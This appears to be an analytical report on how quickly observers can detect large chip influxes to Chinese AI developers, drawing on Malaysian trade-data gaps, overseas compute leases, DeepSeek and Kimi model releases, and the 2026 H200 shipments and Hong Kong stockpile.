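Malaysia is the best place to separate publication lag from recognition lag, since analysts have studied the same trade route at several points. Suspicion came first, and by March 24, 2025, the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, as Fortune (2025) reported from an interview with the Malaysian trade minister. The worry was that servers would arrive there and then be shipped out again.

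Taiwan's figures for that same month included the $1.87 billion of computer exports to Malaysia that Lennart Heim noticed within weeks. The monthly figure had been $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. The jump was a very clear signal, but it also had a possible innocent explanation, because buyers were hurrying to get chips before the AI Diffusion Rule, a planned American limit on exports to many countries, took effect.

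To learn whether chips were moving on to China, Juniewicz used mirror data, comparing the exporter's and the importer's records of the same trade. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. At the Supermicro price, it would correspond to about 180,000 H100e.

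Two countries' records of the same trade rarely match exactly, even when the trade is honest, because the countries may value goods differently, put them under different codes or disagree about whether goods in transit count as exports. Such differences could explain part of the sixfold gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. It is less certain that all the servers contained banned chips.

These chips were visible in China's own import tables. China would normally have published the January 2024 shipments by the end of that March, and the December 2025 shipments in January 2026. Juniewicz's analysis appeared on September 17, 2026. Even if both countries' December figures came out as late as the end of February, recognition lag accounted for more than 200 of the 260 days that the newest shipments went unnoticed. For the oldest shipments, it was about two and a half years.

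Faster customs offices would therefore have made almost no difference. An analyst who ran the same comparison every month could have spotted a widening gap within two or three months of the shipments, in time for the middle case. But one month's gap would have been weak evidence, and waiting several months for a pattern would have used up much of the warning time.

The chips' move from Taiwan to Malaysia became public within 75 days, but their move from Malaysia to China became public only after about 18 months. An observer would have had to act on the March 2025 surge on suspicion, or wait for confirmation longer than even a large influx of chips takes to produce a finished model in the middle case.

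### Chips that China rents abroad

A Chinese company can also rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet. Epoch AI leaves this out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally allowed it. The rented chips are usually already running, so installation adds almost no time. Observers have about four and a half months of warning if the company trains a new model from scratch, and perhaps a month if it improves an existing one.

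*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure assumes that Chinese customers could be using a large part of the cloud capacity that American AI developers have not rented. The lower figure fits press reports, and the author considers it more likely. ChinaTalk's analysts estimate about a million, which would add at least 80 percent to the computing power that China otherwise has.

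ChinaTalk has also tried to check its total for China, including rented chips, by comparing two counts. Counting the supply gave about 2.7 million H100e, and counting the work that Chinese AI companies need to do gave about 2.8 million. The second count involved a lot of guesswork, so the two could easily agree this closely even if the figure for rented chips were off by half a million.

The Institute for Progress estimates that China has remote access to about a million H100e in 2026, out of 4.6 million in all, and will have remote access to 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian news site ServerNews (2026). On those figures, rental would supply more than 40 percent of the increase, so the next large influx could well come through leases.

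Such leases leave traces in records that few people watch for this purpose. The host country's customs tables show the chips arriving, sometimes a year or more before a Chinese tenant starts to use them, but don't identify the tenant. The landlord's accounts may show the revenue but not which customers paid it, and a listed Chinese company may report its spending on leases but not how many chips it got.

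So far, most of what the public knows has come from reporters. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there (recounted in Fortune, 2025). The report came about three months after the trip. That could be long enough to train an existing model further, so readers may have learned of the work only after it was done.

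A more recent report came earlier in the process. Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power, has about $3 billion of leases with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to the Financial Times. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) relays that Tencent is due to use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia under one of these leases. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100e, the rate that Epoch AI's figures imply for the similar B200, this one lease provides 15,000 H100e, more than the small influx of 10,000 H200s. A leak that precedes the first use of the chips is a pre-arrival sign, and the warning could be longer than the training time.

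Until recently no government collected such contracts systematically. In May 2026, after the House of Representatives had passed a revised bill to control remote access, Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the bill's success would depend on how widely the restrictions applied and how well officials could enforce them. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

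Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies with American headquarters are exempt from the second requirement if the exporter reports the transaction.

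Officials could learn of a large lease from these applications and reports before the chips arrive. Leasing would then go from the least visible route to one of the earliest to be noticed, at least for new data centres and honest applicants. The public would gain little, because licence applications are confidential. How officials will interpret "significant" is also unclear, which matters because a tenant could split its needs among several landlords that each supply little.

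### A steady flow or a sudden jump

Supporters of the early view can reply that smugglers may bring in chips in modest numbers month after month rather than in a sudden influx. China's computing power would then grow faster than official records suggest, but no single delivery would produce a jump in capability, and observers who allow for smuggling in their estimates should not be greatly surprised.

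In 2024, Chinese brokers told reporters about orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and even the larger orders on Epoch AI's list were for a few thousand. Such orders could supply many companies without transforming any of them. If the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian trade was spread evenly over two years, it comes to only $133 million, or about 7,500 H100e, a month.

But the average flow was large by 2025. Epoch AI's central estimates are that 159,000 H100e were smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, or about 13,000 and 40,000 a month. A single developer that bought everything smuggled in an average month of 2025 would have received four times the small influx. A developer could also collect chips quietly for a year and switch them all on together, so that gradual arrivals led to a sudden gain in capability.

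Demand for smuggled chips also came in bursts. The H20 ban of April 2025 gave Chinese buyers a strong new reason to buy from smugglers, and both the Supermicro deliveries and the Financial Times report date from the months right after it. Observers could watch for more smuggling after each new restriction, since its date is public in advance or on the day. The November 2026 rule on remote access may have the same effect if companies that lose their rented chips look for smuggled ones.

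Epoch AI publishes quarterly figures, but they cannot show whether the number of chips jumped. Epoch divided its 2024 total among the quarters according to how many H100s Nvidia had made one quarter earlier, and it split 2025 into periods before, during and after the H20 ban. The quarterly pattern is therefore largely an assumption. The estimate for 2025 alone ranges from 189,000 to 1.3 million H100 equivalents, so an extra 100,000 chips in one month could go unnoticed.

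Delivery dates would do much to settle the question. The easiest way to get them is to compare the public Chinese and Malaysian figures month by month, rather than over two years combined. If most of the $3.2 billion gap falls in one quarter, China received roughly 180,000 H100e in a burst, which would be the clearest example supporting the late view. If the gap is about the same every month, at least that route supplied chips steadily. Trial evidence in the Supermicro case could show when the remaining $2 billion of servers were delivered.

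Delivery dates would still not show who received the chips, so investigators would also need the names of the final buyers and the dates their clusters started running. Fifty thousand chips spread across 200 companies would matter far less than the same number in one developer's data center, and no public record yet shows which of these happened.

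## What a model release shows, and how late

If outsiders find no record of the chips, they can still learn something from the model. Its release is the last sign of an influx of chips, and it may not show what caused the gain in capability. People still disagree about how many chips DeepSeek had when its models surprised much of the world in December 2024 and January 2025.

### How long developers hold back finished models

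American developers held back several of their strongest models in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at hacking. On June 9 it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. The public waited 40 to 69 days after learning that such a model existed. The full delay was longer, because Anthropic had the model before announcing it.

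OpenAI's Astra had a similar delay. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) covered the postponement on August 10. On September 1, OpenAI said it would release Astra broadly soon but would at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Outsiders knew about the model at least three weeks before they could use it, and most would at first get a version with weaker cyber abilities. Anyone who judged OpenAI's progress by that version would have underestimated it.

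Some models are never released. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders know about Model 2 only because Anthropic disclosed it in a report.

By November the difference between public and internal models had apparently grown. Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors*) had predicted something like this, but they expected companies to cut back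 on releases to gain an advantage over competitors. The staff Mills describes worry mainly about safety, though either motive lengthens the delay before the public sees a jump in capability.

An unreleased model's results can reveal its abilities. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an unreleased version of Claude had helped produce, so the public learned of the ability before it could test the model. But Anthropic chose to publish that proof, and a developer that wanted to hide its progress would not have done so.

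### Whether Chinese developers are quicker

Chinese developers often publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and examine it. Moonshot, a Beijing company, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its paid service on October 23, 2026, and promised the weights within 12 days, by November 4 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). DeepSeek released the weights of an updated V4-Flash when it put the model into public testing, according to Tech Buzz China.

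These dates show only how quickly the weights follow the first public use. The earlier wait, from finishing a model to its first public use, is harder to measure, but K3.1 Pro gives a rough upper limit. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot made the model by further training K3, which it had released in July. If that training began after K3's release, the training and the release delay together took about three months, so the delay alone was shorter.

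Chinese release delays are probably shorter than the recent American ones, perhaps a few weeks. A developer that trails the leaders has commercial reasons to publish at once, since a model that is impressive in October may look ordinary by January. The delays could lengthen if Chinese models become as good at hacking as the models that Anthropic and OpenAI hesitated to release.

A government could also change the release delay by order. The American government has already become involved in deciding who gets the newest models, and investors and executives complained about its case-by-case approach in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). If Beijing told a developer to keep a model secret, the release delay would have no upper limit, and observers who rely on releases would have no evidence of the model's capabilities. A partial order might mislead them more, because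 the developer could publish a version without the sensitive abilities, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra, and observers would think they had seen the whole gain.

Secrecy would still leave some traces. Someone might leak the facts, as in July 2026, when a transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder and investors spread online with details of the company's chips. Observers might also notice that a developer that normally publishes every few months has stopped publishing. But that would be weak evidence, because a failed training run would have the same effect.

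### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The best-documented surprise from a Chinese developer began with chips that were legal to buy. After American controls barred Nvidia from selling its H100 to China, the company designed the H800 as a substitute it could legally export. Nellis and Lee (2023) reported this on March 21 in *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*.

Legal sales of the H800 lasted about seven months. On October 17, 2023, the US government announced new controls that covered the chip. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule would take effect after 30 days. But on October 23, officials told the company that the rule applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

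| Date | Event | Time since legal H800 sales ended |
|---|---|---|
| March 21, 2023 | Nvidia has an H800 that it can legally export | −7 months |
| October 23, 2023 | Legal sales end | 0 |
| July 2024 | Latest information in V3's training data | 9 months |
| December 26, 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and its technical report | 14 months |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 15 months |
| January 27, 2025 | Investors dump technology shares | 15 months |
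| September 2025 | DeepSeek discloses the chips and hours behind R1 | 23 months |

If DeepSeek bought its H800s while they were legal, it did so 15 to 22 months before the outside world took notice. Training accounts for little of that time. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s and used 2.788 million chip-hours in all. The main run took 2.664 million of these:

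2,664,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips = 1,301 hours, or 54 days

The date of the training data helps show when those 54 days fell. If DeepSeek gathered all its data before the main run began, the run ended in late August 2024 at the earliest. In that case, the release delay for V3 was at most four months, and it may have been much shorter.

This leaves at least ten months between the last legal sale and the end of the main run, which in principle gave an analyst plenty of time. Everyone in the industry knew that Chinese companies were buying the H800. Outsiders did not know that one small company had a few thousand of them and could use them this well. The cluster would also have been hard to find because, at roughly 2 megawatts, it was well below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

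The public was slow to notice V3 even after its release. DeepSeek released the model and its chip count on December 26, but investors didn't react until 32 days later, after R1 came out. Judged by the public's reaction, the warning time for V3 was therefore minus one month at best, and about minus five months if DeepSeek finished the model in late August. Specialists noticed DeepSeek earlier. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek Debates* that their firm, SemiAnalysis, had been writing about the company for months while the American public paid no attention.

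### What DeepSeek disclosed and what it left out

The V3 report was unusually detailed about the final training: it gave the type and number of chips, the hours for each stage, and a cost of $5.576 million, assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour. It also stated plainly that these figures exclude earlier research and experiments. Much of the press coverage left this out, and headlines called V3 a "$6 million model".

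DeepSeek was less open about R1. Its January 2025 paper gave no figures for computing power. They appeared eight months later in a revised version published in *Nature*. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train a first model, R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Including data preparation, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 percent of what V3 took. DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them for preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

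Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how many chips it had altogether. Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s and a number of H20s, which were still legal at the time. According to CTV News, American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the controls began, and Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed that the 512 chips used for R1 were delivered before the restrictions took effect.

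Both accounts could be right, because DeepSeek described the chips it used for particular training runs and the officials described the chips it could get. With 10,000 H800s, the company could have done all the disclosed work on V3 and R1 in about 12 days if the work divided perfectly, so the disclosed figures barely limit how many chips it could have owned.

In January 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek had left the computing power used to train R1 out of its paper because the figure would reveal a larger fleet of chips than the company's account suggested. They were probably wrong about this, because the figure published later was tiny. It presumably omits failed attempts, as such figures usually do, but it would have to omit a great deal to support their argument.

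The dispute matters for warning because observers missed a different sign in each account. If DeepSeek relied on H800s, they overlooked a legal trade that anyone could have followed. If it also had thousands of smuggled H100s, they missed the smuggling, and the release of V3 and R1 did not reveal it.

### More chips, better methods or another model's outputs

R1 shows how much capability can jump without new chips. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, V3 scored 39 percent and R1 scored 80 percent, about the same as OpenAI's o1. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software, the score rose only from 42 to 49 percent. An observer who saw only the mathematics scores might have suspected a huge influx of chips, but the extra computing would have occupied 512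 chips for less than two weeks.

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 caught up about four months later. Patel and colleagues attribute this speed to the newness of the method. They argue that reinforcement learning on an existing model then offered easy gains for little computation, and that followers would fall further behind as the leaders spent more on it.

DeepSeek's V4-Flash update of July 31, 2026, had the same design and size as the April version, and the company credits further training alone for the gains. It says the update beats the preview of its larger V4-Pro on several coding and agent tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, also released in 2026, scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, above GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Outsiders cannot tell from these scores how many chips the further training took,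 and an analyst could not use such scores to identify the first model trained on the H200s shipped in 2026.

Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice known as distillation. DeepSeek disclosed in the V3 report that it had used one of its own R1-series models to improve V3's reasoning. Careful readers could therefore tell, almost a month before R1's release, that DeepSeek had a reasoning model good enough to help train another.

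Whether DeepSeek also learned from American models is disputed. Patel and colleagues think part of its data came from OpenAI's models. Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster* reports that DeepSeek's researchers deny R1 learned by copying other models' reasoning, but accept that V3's web data probably contained some AI-written text. A developer can't distill a model, meaning train on its outputs, before getting access to it. If a Chinese model clearly beat every available American model, distillation could not be the whole explanation.

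The three causes also overlap. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, a technique that greatly reduces the memory a model needs to answer each query. Patel and colleagues say it took several months of staff time and many chip-hours to develop. A better method may be the delayed result of an earlier influx of chips, so an analyst who attributes a jump to "algorithms" has not ruled out chips as a cause.

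### A steady gap makes a jump hard to read

The usual way to judge a Chinese model is to ask how long ago the best American models were equally good. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, as Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measures give different gaps:

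| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model with the public frontier, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026, on average | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | The same comparison over an earlier period | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Scores on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Scores on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

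*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, eight of which keep their questions private. Open models look much closer to the leaders on tests with public questions, perhaps because developers train on similar material. All these measures compare open models with closed ones, but they are a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States because the best open models are now Chinese.

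Even when the gap is steady, a follower can stay three months behind only by improving as fast as the leader, so each of its releases should look like a jump compared with its last. Epoch AI puts the four-month gap at 8 points on its capability index, or about 2 points a month. At that rate, a Chinese developer that released a model every six months would have to gain 12 points each time to keep its place. If an influx of chips brought it a month closer to the frontier, it would gain 14 points instead. An observer would have to notice the extra 2 points, even though the measures above disagree with one another by far more than a month.

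The measured gap can also shrink because of delays in the United States, since the public measures count from an American model's release. If an American company holds a model back for two extra months, a Chinese model will look up to two months closer, although nothing has changed in China. With Mythos Preview, for example, a comparison that starts with the June release leaves out six to ten weeks in which Anthropic's partners already had a model of that class. The long delays that Mills describes would make the public measures even less accurate.

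Nathan Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), as summarised by 4o4 AI, gives another reason not to infer chip supply from the gap between open and closed models. Lambert, who studies open models, is surprised that closed models have not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have. He also thinks closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. If a large American advantage in chips barely shows up in the gap, an influx of chips to China might not show up clearly either.

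### Which evidence would separate the causes, and when

The quickest evidence is what the developer discloses. DeepSeek's disclosure came on the day of release for V3, but eight months after release for R1. Recent Chinese releases have varied in how much detail they include. Moonshot has not said how much data it used to train K3, so Tech Buzz China used the figure for another company's model to estimate the computation. Meituan gave the number of chips in its cluster, but not how long training took or how efficiently the chips ran. When DeepSeek released V4, Huawei announced that its chips supported the model, but did not say which stages of training had used them.

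Disclosure is also least reliable for smuggled chips, where it matters most, because the developer has a strong reason not to list them. DeepSeek did not acknowledge its A100s until 2025, even though High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of them legally in 2021.

How much a developer can serve to users is harder to hide. Tech Buzz China estimates from DeepSeek's revenue and prices that its paid services process about 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. In the leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China estimates that this many chips could handle 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they ran mostly the smaller V4-Flash, so the paid services do not require a hidden supply of imported chips. If DeepSeek were suddenly handling 50 trillion tokens a day with the same model, the most likely explanation would be new chips, either bought or rented.

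This sign could appear before a new model does. Analysts would need to compare the same model at different times, because a new model may need less hardware to run. According to Patel and colleagues, multi-head latent attention cut the memory that each query needs for the earlier conversation by about 93 percent, and outsiders can mistake a saving like that for a delivery of chips. Low prices are even weaker evidence. Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that DeepSeek was selling its service at cost to win customers.

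The most convincing sign of a large new supply of chips would be a lasting break in the trend. Rivals can copy a published method within months, and Patel and colleagues expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's improvements almost immediately. A lead from a better method should therefore fade as others catch up, while a lead from chips should last as long as the chip advantage does. The gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has been wider since, which fits a clever method better than a large new supply of chips.

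The number of developers that improved also helps to identify the cause. If several Chinese companies with different designs moved closer to the frontier in the same few months, a shared cause becomes more likely, such as a large licensed delivery of chips. A jump by only one company points more towards its own methods or a delivery that only it received.

For both tests, an analyst would need at least two more rounds of releases to tell a lasting break from a one-off result. If a developer releases a model every three to six months, two rounds take six months to a year, and by then the developer could have trained another model on the same chips.

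## The H200 shipments to China, 2025 to 2026

Nvidia's licensed sales of the H200 to China test the three views better than any other recent case because almost every stage left some public trace. The case is also unusual in that the American government permitted very large shipments and Nvidia built chips for them, but the Chinese government then kept most of the chips out. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong, across the border from the developers who wanted them.

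An H200 needed approval from both the American and Chinese governments before it could reach a mainland data centre. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) explains that Beijing grants import permission separately from the American export licence. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, decides on each purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A forecast based only on American decisions would have greatly overestimated how many chips arrived.

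### What happened and when the public learned of it

Where nobody has disclosed the date of an event, the lag in the table is the longest that the other dates allow.

| What happened | When the public learned of it | Lag | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025: Trump permits H200 sales to approved Chinese customers | December 2025 | None | Official announcement |
| January 13, 2026: the Commerce Department starts to review applications case by case | January 13 | None | Official rule |
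| After January 13: the department approves about ten Chinese buyers | May | Up to 4.5 months | Press sources |
| By July 14: the first few chips ship | July 14 | Up to 6 months | Official testimony |
| Probably mid-July to mid-August: ByteDance and Tencent receive about 10,000 chips each | August 18 | Up to 5 weeks | Press sources |
| October 21: a university names its supplier for two H200 cards | October 21 | None | Tender record |
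| Probably after mid-July: about 600,000 chips collect in Hong Kong | November 5 | Up to 16 weeks | Press sources |
| July 27 to October 25: Nvidia makes $2.4 billion of licensed sales | November 17 | 23 to 113 days | Revenue report |
| By November 17: Nvidia stops shipping | November 17 | Unknown | Revenue report |

The first two steps were public as soon as they happened because they were themselves announcements. The approvals took longer to become public. Reuters reported in May that the United States had cleared ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Some of those approvals may have dated from January, while others may have been only days old.

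On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that "very few" H200s had shipped under the licences and called the quantity "trivial", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. This was the only step at which an official reported actual deliveries before the press did. The next day, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that the group of licensed buyers was growing nonetheless.

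Kessler was speaking about both mainland China and Hong Kong, so if he was right, nearly all the licensed chips in either place arrived after mid-July. The ByteDance and Tencent deliveries would then have arrived no more than five weeks before the Financial Times reported them on August 18. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) relays the newspaper's report that the chips had come "in recent weeks", that each company had American permission to buy up to 100,000 H200s, and that Chinese regulators wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland.

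The October tender was the quickest sign and the least important. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which is on the American list of organisations that exporters need special permission to supply, chose a local company to provide two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. The record does not show whether the cards arrived or where they came from. It suggests that H200s were for sale in China outside the ten licensed companies, which outsiders already knew.

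On November 5, Reuters reported, citing two people, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting to enter the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) carried the report the next day. Reuters said the size of the stockpile had not been reported before, which is true only of the chips in Hong Kong. The Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s made largely for Chinese customers, though the version relayed by Tom's Hardware doesn't say where. Readers could therefore have known about a stockpile of similar size 11 weeks earlier.

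The revenue figures came last, on November 17, when Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 25. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H200. She added that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China", according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reports that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast.

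Nvidia's forecast to investors for the same quarter was misleading because it included no data-centre computing revenue from China. The licensed sales were also too small to stand out in the total. They made up only about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter, roughly the margin of error that the company had given for its forecast.

Anonymous sources were the first to report every large count of chips: 10,000 for each company, then 500,000, then 600,000. These reports came quickly, but they depended on people choosing to talk, and none of the companies that Reuters approached in November replied. Nvidia's figure was the only one attributed to a named person, and it came three months after the first big deliveries.

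### Whether customs data showed the stockpile first

Reuters attributed its figure of 600,000 chips to people with knowledge of the matter and cited no trade statistics, though the stockpile may have appeared in them. Hong Kong publishes each month's trade figures towards the end of the following month, so those for August and September should have been out by November 5. If the chips arrived at an even pace between July 14 and November 5, about two-thirds of them, or 410,000, had arrived by the end of September.

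The chips should also have been visible in import data. At about $38,000 each, a rough price explained below, 600,000 chips are worth $23 billion, or around $6 billion for each month of that period. In March 2025, imports by mainland China and Hong Kong under the three main computer codes jumped by $9.9 billion, which was easy to see. A rise of $6 billion sustained for several months should also be easy to see, unless the importer declared a low value or used another code.

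American import and tariff data should provide a second record of the shipments. The arrangement requires an American laboratory to test the chips and put a 25 percent tariff on those that pass through the country on their way to China. If the whole stockpile took that route, it added about $23 billion to American imports and about $5.8 billion to tariff receipts. The trade figures for August were due in early October, a month before the Reuters report. But the rule allows testing by sample, so only a fraction of the chips may have entered the United States.

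Customs offices had probably published most of the evidence before Reuters did, but nobody publicly interpreted it correctly. That would be the same failure as in Malaysia. An analyst can check whether the chips are piling up in Hong Kong by comparing its imports of computer equipment with its re-exports to the mainland for each month from July to October. Chips that stay in Hong Kong raise imports but not re-exports, so the gap should widen by several billion dollars a month. If it doesn't, either the chips are not in Hong Kong or somebody recorded them as something else.

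### Why $2.4 billion does not match 600,000 chips

Nvidia's disclosure and the Reuters report cannot describe the same sales. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 per chip, which is implausibly low for an H200 because Nvidia asks about $11,400 for a much weaker workstation card.

Nvidia has not published what it charges Chinese customers, but three reported prices give a range. One person told Reuters that sellers were offering an eight-chip H200 server on the mainland for more than 6 million yuan at the end of October, about three times the price a year before. The 6 million yuan was an asking price, and nobody has confirmed a sale. The third price is the university's. At about 6.5 yuan to the dollar, they come to:

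| Price per chip | Source of the price | Chips that $2.4 billion would buy | Value of 600,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $38,000 | One-eighth of a server, late 2025 | 62,000 | $23 billion |
| $67,000 | University purchase, October 2026 | 36,000 | $40 billion |
| $115,000 | One-eighth of a server's asking price, late October 2026 | 21,000 | $69 billion |

The lowest price is the best guide, and Nvidia's own is probably lower still, because the server price includes other parts and a dealer's margin. At $20,000 per chip, the licensed sales would amount to 120,000 chips, only a fifth of the stockpile. How Nvidia accounts for the American government's 25 percent share makes little difference. If the $2.4 billion is what remained after that share, customers paid $3.2 billion, and the gap between the licensed sales and the stockpile is almost as wide.

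Most of the stockpile has probably not been sold yet. A company records revenue when it sells a product, not when it moves its own stock to a warehouse. The August report that Nvidia was holding half a million H200s supports this, as does the number of chips known to have reached the mainland. Reuters was told that "several" large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If several means five or six, that is 50,000 to 60,000 chips, close to the 62,000 that $2.4 billion would buy at the lowest price. The price is a rough estimate, so the match is partly luck, but it is what we would expect if Nvidia had recorded revenue only for the chips that Beijing let in.

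Alternatively, server makers such as Lenovo may have bought the chips and now hold them. Nvidia might then have recorded the sales under the server maker's country rather than as licensed sales to China. Tom's Hardware reports that in August Lenovo and other partners were dealing with Chinese customers over these chips. This explanation is therefore plausible for some of the stock, but there is no direct evidence for it.

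The timing of the sales cannot explain the gap. If Nvidia had sold the chips before the quarter began on July 27, Kessler could hardly have called shipments trivial on July 14. If it had sold them after the quarter ended on October 25, it would have made some $20 billion of sales in the 11 days before the Reuters report, and it would not then have left licensed Hopper sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

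The 600,000 figure may be wrong. It comes from two unnamed people, who could have been counting chips that customers had reserved or that were still in Taiwan. The earlier figure of 500,000 makes a large error less likely, though the same people may have talked to both news organisations.

Who owns the chips affects how much warning a shipment would give. If Nvidia still owns them, their release would require both Beijing's approval and Nvidia resuming shipments, and the sales would appear in Nvidia's accounts. If server makers or Chinese companies already own them, the chips could cross the border with only Beijing's approval, and Nvidia's revenue would not change.

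### How the three views fare

The early view fits the case of the chips that ByteDance and Tencent received. The public knew of them at most five weeks after they arrived. The middle estimate is that a developer needs 7.5 months to turn 10,000 H200s into a new model, which leaves more than six months of warning. Even in the fastest case, where a developer improves an existing model in two months, just under four weeks remained on August 18.

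It does much worse on size. The early forecasts of one to three million chips for 2026 were estimates of what Washington might permit, and Washington did license up to about a million, assuming all ten buyers had the same limit. But perhaps 60,000 chips were known to have reached the mainland by early November. An observer who had raised the alarm in December, January and May would have been wrong three times, and might have had trouble getting attention in August, when the first real batches came.

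The stockpile fits the ambiguity view because an influx has to be usable, and it is hard to say whether 600,000 chips in Hong Kong qualify. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs border, and it lacks the electricity to run the chips, as Tom's Hardware and The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* both report. The chips might enter the mainland next month, wait for years or go to buyers elsewhere. Selling them elsewhere has become more attractive. According to a Chinese translation of the November call, Kress said customers were renewing long-term rentals of Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, so Nvidia should have little trouble finding other customers.

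The purpose of the chips is clearer in this case than in most. The Information reported in July that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, and wanted them to use Chinese processors first for inference. If companies obeyed, an analyst could judge a given batch much more likely than usual to be for training. The same report put total approvals at under 200,000 chips, a third of the stockpile.

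The late view gets the least support, but licensed chips were not a fair test of it. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, but none said how many. The unofficial asking price of an H200 server on the mainland tripled in a year. If tens of thousands of extra chips had been smuggled out of Hong Kong every month, the price should have fallen, or at least risen more slowly. The increase is hard to reconcile with that many smuggled chips, though it is not proof, because demand for Hopper chips rose everywhere in that time. Observers who can get regular price quotes would have a signal that appears within days and reflects both smuggled and licensed chips.

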